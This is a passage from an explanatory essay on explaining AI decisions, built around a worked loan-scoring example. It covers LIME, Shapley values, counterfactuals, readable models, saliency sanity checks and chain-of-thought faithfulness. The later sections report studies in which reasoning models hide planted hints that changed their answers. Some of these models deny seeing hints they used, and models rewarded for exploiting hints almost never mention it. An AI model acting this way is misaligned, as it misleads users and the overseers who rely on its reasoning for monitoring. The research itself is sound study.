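Both fits describe the model correctly. A missed payment lowers the score by 20 points for applicants who haven't moved recently and by 40 for those who have. So −30 is the average effect across all eight applicants, and −40 is the effect on her score. Income always counts for 10 points because it doesn't interact with any other factor.

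In a less tidy model, the choice of neighbourhood can even determine whether an input seems to help or hurt. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell fitted straight lines to different stretches of the same curve around the same point. Some lines sloped up and others down, and one predicted a score of −10 where the true score was 91.5. They compare the problem to telling a driver how to go north. Pointing works for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that random sampling adds some further uncertainty to LIME's explanations.

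### Shapley values: dividing up the score

A lender may prefer to give the applicant a number for each input, with the numbers adding up to the difference between the model's output and a starting point. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP for calculating these numbers. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference as the amount to be divided.

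That starting point, or *baseline*, can be another applicant. Take someone with a stable income, no missed payment and no recent move, who scores 70. The question is then why the refused applicant scored 10 *rather than 70*. To answer it, change the baseline applicant's facts into hers one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step. The order matters. If the missed payment comes before the recent move, it takes off 20 points, and if it comes after, it takes off 40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

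φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ]·[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Three facts can be arranged in six orders. The missed payment comes before the move in three of them and after it in the other three, and its effect averages to −30 across the six. The move takes off 10 points in three orders and 30 in the other three, so its share is −20. Losing the stable income takes off 10 in every order, so its share is −10. The three shares add up to −60, the full drop from 70 to 10.

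Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline score plus the shares equals the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets no share.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

They show that only the Shapley value has all three. They also show that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weights take a particular form. With three inputs, that form gives equal weight to the six mixtures of baseline and applicant, and infinite weight to the baseline and the applicant themselves. The fitted formula then has to match the model exactly for both, whereas the equally weighted surrogate missed the refused applicant by 5 points.

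The proof of uniqueness leaves the choice of baseline open. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who has also recently moved and has no stable income, but who has never missed a payment, scores 50 and gets the loan. The missed payment accounts for the entire −40, because nothing else differs. If the lender instead compares her with someone who has also missed a payment, but who has a stable income and no recent move, that applicant also scores 50 and gets the loan. The move then accounts for −30, income for −10, and the missed payment for nothing. The lender could therefore truthfully tell her that the missed payment accounts for all of the difference or for none of it, depending on which successful applicant it compares her with.

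In practice, SHAP users usually average over many baselines drawn from a dataset, which seems more neutral than choosing one. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 45, and the shares are −5 for income, −17.5 for the missed payment and −12.5 for the move. These shares explain why the applicant scored 10 rather than 45, but no applicant can score 45, and a refused applicant is more likely to wonder why she didn't reach 50. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that the average may be an outcome that nobody who understood the situation would expect.

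Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that the Shapley value can be applied to a model in so many ways that the uniqueness result loses its meaning. One of these ways, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, fills in missing inputs with their expected values given the known ones. This can give a share to an input that the model never uses, because knowing that input changes the expected values of the others. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on ten facts about diabetes patients, and it ignored seven of them. All seven still received non-zero shares with this method, but they received zero when missing inputs were filled in from a fixed baseline.

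The way developers record the data also affects the explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows with an example that if the baseline sets every input to zero, being male can get a share of a man's result only if the data records "male" as 1 rather than 0. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that recording age in bands instead of years can also change how important age appears.

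Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested how much the choice of baseline affects an explanation. They simulated credit records and trained a model to decline the riskiest 20% of applicants. They explained each decline by comparing the applicant with others who had only just passed, first with a broad sample of them and then with the ones most similar to her. Switching baselines changed the main reason for 32% of the declines. Removing the model's errors, by replacing its estimates with the true risks known from the simulation, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

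Sudjianto and Burakov describe one case, chosen because changing the comparison group altered the explanation by an unusually large amount. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her credit limit. Her risk was 1.76 units higher than that of the broad sample. Her late payments added 1.87 units, partly offset by other facts in her favour, and her use of credit counted very slightly in her favour. The most similar applicants had all paid late as well, but on average were using only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, her use of credit became the main reason for her higher risk, at 1.14 units, and the contribution of her late payments fell to 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice between these groups to the lender's policy, and the official guidance on US credit notices describes more than one acceptable comparison.

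### Counterfactuals: what would have had to differ

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues define it, states that a model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a person was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it if their income had been £45,000.

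To find a counterfactual for a case x, a developer keeps the trained model fixed and searches for a changed case x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wanted and d measures how far x′ is from x. The developer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each change by that input's typical spread in the data (its median distance from the median). This tends to produce answers that change only a few things.

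Two changes would have got the refused applicant her loan, and neither includes anything unnecessary:

- no missed payment, with everything else the same
- a stable income together with no recent move, despite the missed payment

Both counterfactuals bring her to exactly 50. Neither a stable income alone nor the lack of a recent move alone would have been enough. Erasing the missed payment is the closer counterfactual if every change counts as one step, but the other is closer if the developer counts that erasure as three steps. The suggested formula doesn't help here because it divides by a fact's typical spread, which is usually zero for yes-or-no facts.

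Wachter and colleagues show that a poor measure of distance can produce an explanation that is true of a model but makes no sense to the person receiving it. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and asked what scores would have given each student an average prediction. One student had an undergraduate grade average of 2.7 and 18.3 on the entrance exam. With plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the measure they recommend, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9, which is also true of the network and which the student could understand.

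Some researchers recommend giving people several counterfactuals rather than the single closest one. Rudin doubts that this is enough, because the useful counterfactual is the one the person can most easily bring about, and a lender rarely knows whether an applicant would find it easier to save money or to get a better job. Acting on a counterfactual may also fail to change the outcome, since changing one fact about a person's life tends to change others.

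### Why correct answers differ

All of these answers come from the same formula and the same applicant:

| Explanation | Question it answers | Stable income | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for all eight applicants | What weighted sum best imitates the model overall? | +10 | −30 | −20 |
| Surrogate for her and her nearest neighbours | What would changing one fact about her do? | +10 | −40 | −30 |
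| Shapley, baseline of 70 | Why 10 rather than 70? | −10 | −30 | −20 |
| Shapley, baseline of 50 with no missed payment | Why didn't she do as well as this applicant? | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Shapley, baseline of 50 with a missed payment | Why didn't she do as well as that one? | −10 | 0 | −30 |
| Shapley, average baseline | Why 10 rather than 45? | −5 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Counterfactual | What would have got her the loan? | change, with the move | or change this alone | change, with income |

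Much of the disagreement comes from the extra 20 points the applicant loses for having both a missed payment and a recent move. The model doesn't assign those points to either fact. The Shapley value splits them evenly when the baseline has neither fact, and assigns them all to the missed payment when the baseline applicant has already moved. The surrogate for her nearest neighbours assigns the full 20 points to each fact. This correctly gives the effect of changing one fact alone, but adding the two effects counts the 20 points twice. She would gain 40 points without the missed payment and 30 without the move, but with neither she would gain 50 rather than 70.

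The rest comes from the choice of comparison. "Why was I refused?" nearly always means "why was I refused when someone else wasn't?", and there is more than one sensible choice for that someone else. The two baselines that score 50 are her two counterfactuals. With either one, the Shapley shares fall only on the facts she would have had to change.

For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that a neutral baseline rarely exists, so using zeros, averages or medians can shift the whole explanation. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares several reasonable baselines and finds the results "far from interchangeable". *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that a new background dataset changes the quantity SHAP is estimating, so collecting more data cannot settle which baseline is right. Surrogates have the same problem with the choice of neighbourhood. *Which Explanation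 Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that eight methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model locally but with different neighbourhoods and measures of error, and that no method can be best for every neighbourhood.

Once the question is fixed, the lender's model determines a single right answer, so these explanations are not arbitrary. But "the missed payment lowered your score by 40 points" is incomplete until the lender adds "compared with whom", and a lender that leaves this out has considerable freedom to choose which reason comes first.

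### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin thinks that institutions making high-stakes decisions should mostly stop using models that need this kind of explanation. She argues that a surrogate that matched the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so any surrogate for a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, it disagrees with it in one case out of ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is one of those cases. A surrogate can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. A readable model avoids these problems because people read the model that produced the decision.

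She also points out that if people typing in the 130-odd factors for COMPAS make mistakes 1% of the time, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this. They could see the omission at once in a readable model.

Rudin's argument for readable models would persuade few lenders if those models predicted much worse, so it depends heavily on her claim that they usually don't. DARPA's call for proposals had illustrated the supposed trade-off with a chart of learning methods, on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the axes have no units and that the chart isn't based on data. She also expects accurate readable models to exist because a finite dataset usually allows many different models that fit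 it almost equally well. She calls these the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. She presents this as a hypothesis, supported by the fact that very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same data. Even if she is right that such a model probably exists, a developer may not find it.

She therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a burden of proof on whoever uses the black box, and predicts that it would rule out nearly all black boxes for such decisions. This standard is demanding because proving that no readable model exists is much harder than failing to find one. Her weaker proposal would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods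 are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce and would bring much of the same benefit.

One reply is that her claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to surrogates offered as substitutes for the model. "Without the missed payment you would have scored 50" is not a copy of the model, and it is exactly true. Brent Mittelstadt's chapter *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* suggests treating even a surrogate as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements about the original model. On that view, the −40 for the refused applicant's missed payment supports the true statement that a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points for people who have recently moved, and isn't a bad copy of the lender's formula. With a real black box, though, someone still has to find out where such a statement stops being true.

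Another reply is that people can't always read "readable" models. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can take in a weighted sum with hundreds of inputs, even if every weight is visible. Mittelstadt thinks a person can grasp a whole model only if it is fairly simple, and can at best understand a larger one a part at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues also see an advantage in methods that work on any model, because a developer can use them to compare several models, including new kinds as they are developed.

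Wachter and colleagues give a more practical reason for not disclosing how a model works. Companies want to keep their models secret, and a counterfactual gives the applicant something useful while revealing very little. Rudin agrees that secrecy is the main obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if three published rules predicted as well, and she sees no solution except regulation.

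### Whether readable models lose accuracy

Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well on the data, and one won a prize. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data and make larger improvements.

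Recent comparisons on data in tables mostly support her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the values, on health-survey data. This model scored 0.8430. Two widely used methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.8439 and 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, 0.8440. These differences are far smaller than 0.005, the smallest difference the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The explainable boosting machine made predictions for all 88,413 people in the test in a tenth of a second, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

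*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of TabICL, a model for tabular data, so that each prediction is a weighted combination of known cases, with weights that people can inspect. Across 55 datasets, three versions of the changed model averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, compared with 82.91% for an opaque counterpart and 83.33% for the best version of TabICL. Their average accuracy was therefore at most 0.54 percentage points lower. The changed model is still only partly readable, because people can see which known cases counted and how much, but an opaque network determines which cases are similar.

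Other results are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network matched XGBoost, a leading tree-based method, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. It beat the simpler readable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that those models do sometimes lose accuracy. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen kinds on 216 datasets. Models built to use as few conditions as possible took significantly longer to train. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines and short algebraic formulas found by search did best. A lender that finds one small decision tree inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a black box.

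Readable models work well on tables because the columns already have meanings. A single pixel does not, so a short rule about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. For images, Rudin relies on *prototype networks*, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with typical examples, then adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on, though harder to train. Unlike a heat map, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the output. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a person who sees that two patches match may not know whether colour, shape or background made them match.

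Nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a large language model, so Rudin's rule would not exclude large language models from tasks that need their abilities. It could still exclude them from scoring loan applications, where a table of facts is enough. Jingyi Sun's thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studies the explanations that people use instead: highlighted words in the input, reasons in ordinary prose, and the steps a model writes out before it answers. Researchers often produce the highlights with LIME or Shapley values, treating each word or fragment of a word as an input. In one of Sun's examples, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and the highlighted words include the name "Rodney". The name matters because it appears in both texts, but a separate number for each word can't show that, so some methods score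 pairs or groups of words together.

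## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation of the lender's refusal can be checked against the formula, but nobody can read a large network's computation well enough to check an explanation of it the same way. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They randomize the model's weights, delete parts of the input, or plant a cue whose influence they can measure, and see whether the explanation fits what happens.

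### Scrambling the model

For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the most important pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that some of these maps look very like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. So a map can trace the bird in a picture that the network has classified as a bird, and look like a sensible explanation, without containing any information about the network.

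Their first test replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that explains what the network learned should then change a lot. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed this test. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

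In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. A network trained this way can memorise its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones because the labels follow no pattern. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. They argue that if a method gives much the same map after diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

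Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, stopped correlating with those in the original map almost immediately. A person looking at the two maps could easily miss this change.

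These tests can expose a bad method but can't show that a map is correct. Whether a method fails also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. The choice of images likely matters because a map of a picture with a single bird has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

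### Deleting the inputs

A second kind of test changes the input but not the model. Sun describes two standard versions for explanations that highlight words. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence in its output, and *sufficiency* measures whether the model gives the same output when only those words remain.

Both work on the refused applicant if "deleting" a fact means replacing it with the corresponding fact about the applicant who scores 70, with a stable income, no missed payment and no recent move:

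| Facts named in the explanation | Score without them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 20, refuse | 60, approve |
| Missed payment | 50, approve | 50, approve |
| Missed payment and recent move | 60, approve | 20, refuse |

The misleading letter that gave her income as the reason fails both tests. The explanation that cites the missed payment passes the first but not the second, because she would not have been denied the loan for that alone. Only the last explanation passes both.

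Text is harder, because a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because the sentence no longer makes sense, not because the deleted word was important. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without the inputs in question, which avoids this problem but tests a different model from the one that made the decision. Retraining is also impossible for anyone without access to the model, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

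More recent work has compared tests as well as methods. Sun scored highlighted words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on several measures. Pairs of phrases did best on most of them, but comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, traded off against agreement with the passages people had marked as relevant, which measures plausibility. Sun also found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good at showing whether a model had used a document it was given, so a good score on one test may not help with a user's question.

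### When methods disagree

Someone who can't tell which explanation is faithful might run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods, and 22 said they almost always used more than one on the same output. Twenty-one had often found that the results disagreed. They rarely minded if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales, but they did mind if the methods picked different inputs as most important, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

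The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on several models and four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records with seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

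In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. The lender could truthfully attribute 40 points or none to the applicant's missed payment, depending on whom it compared her with. But a data scientist who doesn't know what each method compares can't tell whether the methods disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right, since guided backpropagation agrees rather well with an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

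### What attributions cannot guarantee

Better testing might identify the best attribution method, but some common uses of attributions have a deeper problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines what a person can infer from an attribution about how the model would respond if an input changed. An applicant seeking recourse needs to know this, as does a doctor checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

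Their main theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is *linear* if, whenever the model adds up one function per input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

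The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case in question, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size are usually flexible enough.

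Now suppose a person must decide from an attribution whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Call the probability of recognising a model of the first kind the specificity, and the probability of recognising one of the second kind the sensitivity, each taken for the worst case among such models. Then, whatever rule the person uses to read the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

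Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose a lender's model scores people on income alone, the average score over the baseline is 45, and an applicant earning £30,000 scores 55. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference between her score and the average, which is +10. It would be +10 whether the score was rising or falling with income at £30,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model in the class has both.

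The theorem does not cover the three yes-or-no facts in the lender's original model, but a share of zero can still be mistaken for no effect. When the refused applicant was compared with a successful applicant who had also missed a payment, her missed payment got a share of zero, yet she would have scored 40 points more without it. Bilodeau and colleagues found the same inference in a published study of cancer trials, which concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival result.

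The theorem shows that SHAP's shares are not enough to answer this kind of question, not that SHAP calculates them wrongly. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. And because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, attributions could still work well on a particular trained network.

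Bilodeau and colleagues tested this last possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

They recommend running the model on changed inputs. For a model with ten inputs whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs, so this won't work for every pixel of a photograph, but it is practical for many loan models. The theorem also doesn't threaten counterfactual explanations, because developers find them by running the model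 on the changed case.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

A user can get an explanation from a language model just by asking, without any separate method. The clearest example of how this goes wrong is the earlier case of adding 36 and 59, where the explanation was plausible but false. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of research articles, researchers traced the sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular properties of the text.

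In the path that estimated the sum's rough size, features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5. The answer requires both paths, since the number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use, but the rough path has no counterpart in the method taught at school.

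After Claude replied that it carried the one, the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the question had not prompted a switch to the schoolbook method. They also had evidence that the features affect the model's output. In a journal citation where the model had to predict the year 1995, replacing the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

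The researchers say the model has no "metacognitive" insight into this capability. The case is small, and Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Still, the model gave a correct answer and a sound explanation that was not faithful, which shows that correctness and soundness are poor evidence of faithfulness.

Claude gave that explanation after its answer. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use that text to produce the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step in its written reasoning. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation for which they could find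 no evidence. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer.

### Planting a hint

Tracing takes hours of work for each short prompt, so most studies of chains of thought use planted hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

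Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other arguments for those answers and did not mention the cues.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because someone prompted them to, but by 2025 companies were training *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before answering. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length is not evidence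 that it discloses what influenced the answer. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rates only modestly before they levelled off.

Young extended the test to twelve reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The models changed their answers to match the hint in 10,276 cases. By his strictest measure, the rate at which they acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The highest rates are far above those of 2025, but even at 89.9%, about one chain in ten omits a hint that changed the answer.

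A user may not see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning that twelve models wrote before answering with the answers they then gave to the user. In 55.4% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, only the reasoning mentioned the hint. In 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned it, and in the remaining third or so, the final answer did. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using them to answer it.

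### Whether the tests agree

Whether a chain of thought is found to "mention" a hint depends heavily on the method of judging. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) judged the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first was a search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a vote by three language models on the cases the search had missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

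| Model | Phrase search | Search and vote | Hint given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve for faithfulness by the second method and seventh by the third. The methods differ most on hints that appeal to someone's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the second method counted the chain as faithful and the third did not, while the reverse happened twice. Many of the 883 chains apparently mentioned the hint in passing and then gave other grounds for the answer.

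Young doesn't say which method is right, but the stricter standard seems better for explanations. A letter that mentioned the applicant's missed payment but attributed the decision to her income would pass a phrase search and still mislead her. His results also mean that DeepSeek-R1's apparent improvement, from 39% in Anthropic's study to 74.8% in his, may have little to do with the model, because the prompts, the model version and the judging all differed.

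Other tests alter the chain of thought, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with dots, and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning apparently wasn't needed. A test by Tutek and colleagues instead makes the model unlearn the content of one reasoning step at a time.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether six such tests measure the same thing. They trained three small models to do better on one test and then checked the others. If faithfulness were a single quality, improving on one test should improve the scores on all of them. Among four tests that alter the chain of thought, training towards one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Training towards the unlearning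 test improved the other scores more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons.

Some of the tests conflict because they require different things of the model's answer. One requires the answer to change when the chain contains a mistake, and another requires it to stay the same when someone rewords the chain. A model that ignored its written reasoning would fail the first test and pass the second. A weakness of the unlearning test is that making a model unlearn irrelevant or scrambled text can also change the score substantially, according to a 2026 finding by Mitsuhashi and colleagues cited in Sun's thesis. So a claim that a model's reasoning is "80% faithful" means little without the name of the test.

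### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and they worry especially about people who rely on it as if it were. In their analysis of 1,000 recent papers on the technique, about 21.7% treated the written reasoning as an explanation that a system or a safety argument depended on, including in fields such as medicine and law. These arguments fail if the text doesn't match the computation. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, adds cases in which a model wrote down a mistake and never corrected it but still reached the right answer, so a reader following the written steps would reach a different one.

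Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text can't include everything that happens in a large network, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest false. They first reproduced the discouraging result, with at least 80% of chains failing the hint test in every setting they tried. They then ran other tests on the chains that failed. For one small Llama model, at least half of those that could take the unlearning test contained a step that mattered to the answer. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain that never mentioned it, which means that the written reasoning helped produce the answer.

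Their most direct evidence comes from generating more than one chain. If a model leaves out a hint only because it is summarising, the hint should appear in some of its other chains. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that it appeared in at least one of sixteen chains rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, generating more chains made almost no difference. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, this second result looks more like unfaithfulness than incompleteness.

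The distinction between the two is sound, but it helps the recipient of an explanation less than it may seem to, because she normally gets one chain of thought, not sixteen. Some omissions also matter more than others. If the lender's letter discussed only the applicant's income and recent move, every sentence could be true, and she would still not know about the fact that took the most points off her score.

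The more persuasive defence of chains of thought is that they don't have to be complete to be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can be highly informative to someone monitoring a model for bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the computation exactly. Zaman and Srivastava accept that not all chains are faithful, and note that Barez and colleagues also value them for monitoring and want additional checks on them. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both would let an investigator use a chain of thought as a lead but wouldn't let a hospital treat it as proof of how a model reached a diagnosis.

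Such leads are much better at revealing an influence than at ruling one out. In Anthropic's study, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Suppose a language model that assesses loans writes that an applicant's recent move counted against her, and its decision changes when someone removes the move from her file. The lender then has good evidence that the move mattered. But if the reasoning never mentions her birthplace, the lender has learned very little about whether it played a part, and would have to change the birthplace and run the model again to find out.

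## Whether explanations make a system intelligible

An explanation can be true of a model without helping the person who receives it understand the model. The lender could send the refused applicant its formula, which is perfectly faithful, but if she can't follow it, the model stays as opaque to her as before. Intelligibility therefore depends on the person as well as the explanation. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) accordingly defines a system as explainable when it comes with an explanation that puts the people concerned in a position to understand why it decided as it did.

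"Understanding" a lender's model can mean feeling that one understands it, being able to predict its decisions, or knowing when those decisions will be mistaken. A person can have one of these without the others. A loan officer who has learned the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment" may feel sure of it and still be wrong about the model's decision for one kind of applicant in eight. If she memorises the formula, she can predict every score but still not know which of the refused applicants would have repaid. For that she needs to know something about the world, perhaps that a soldier's recent move to a new base is weak evidence of whether he pays his debts.

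In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Looking at what someone can do after receiving an explanation is safer than relying on these terms.

### How people explain things to one another

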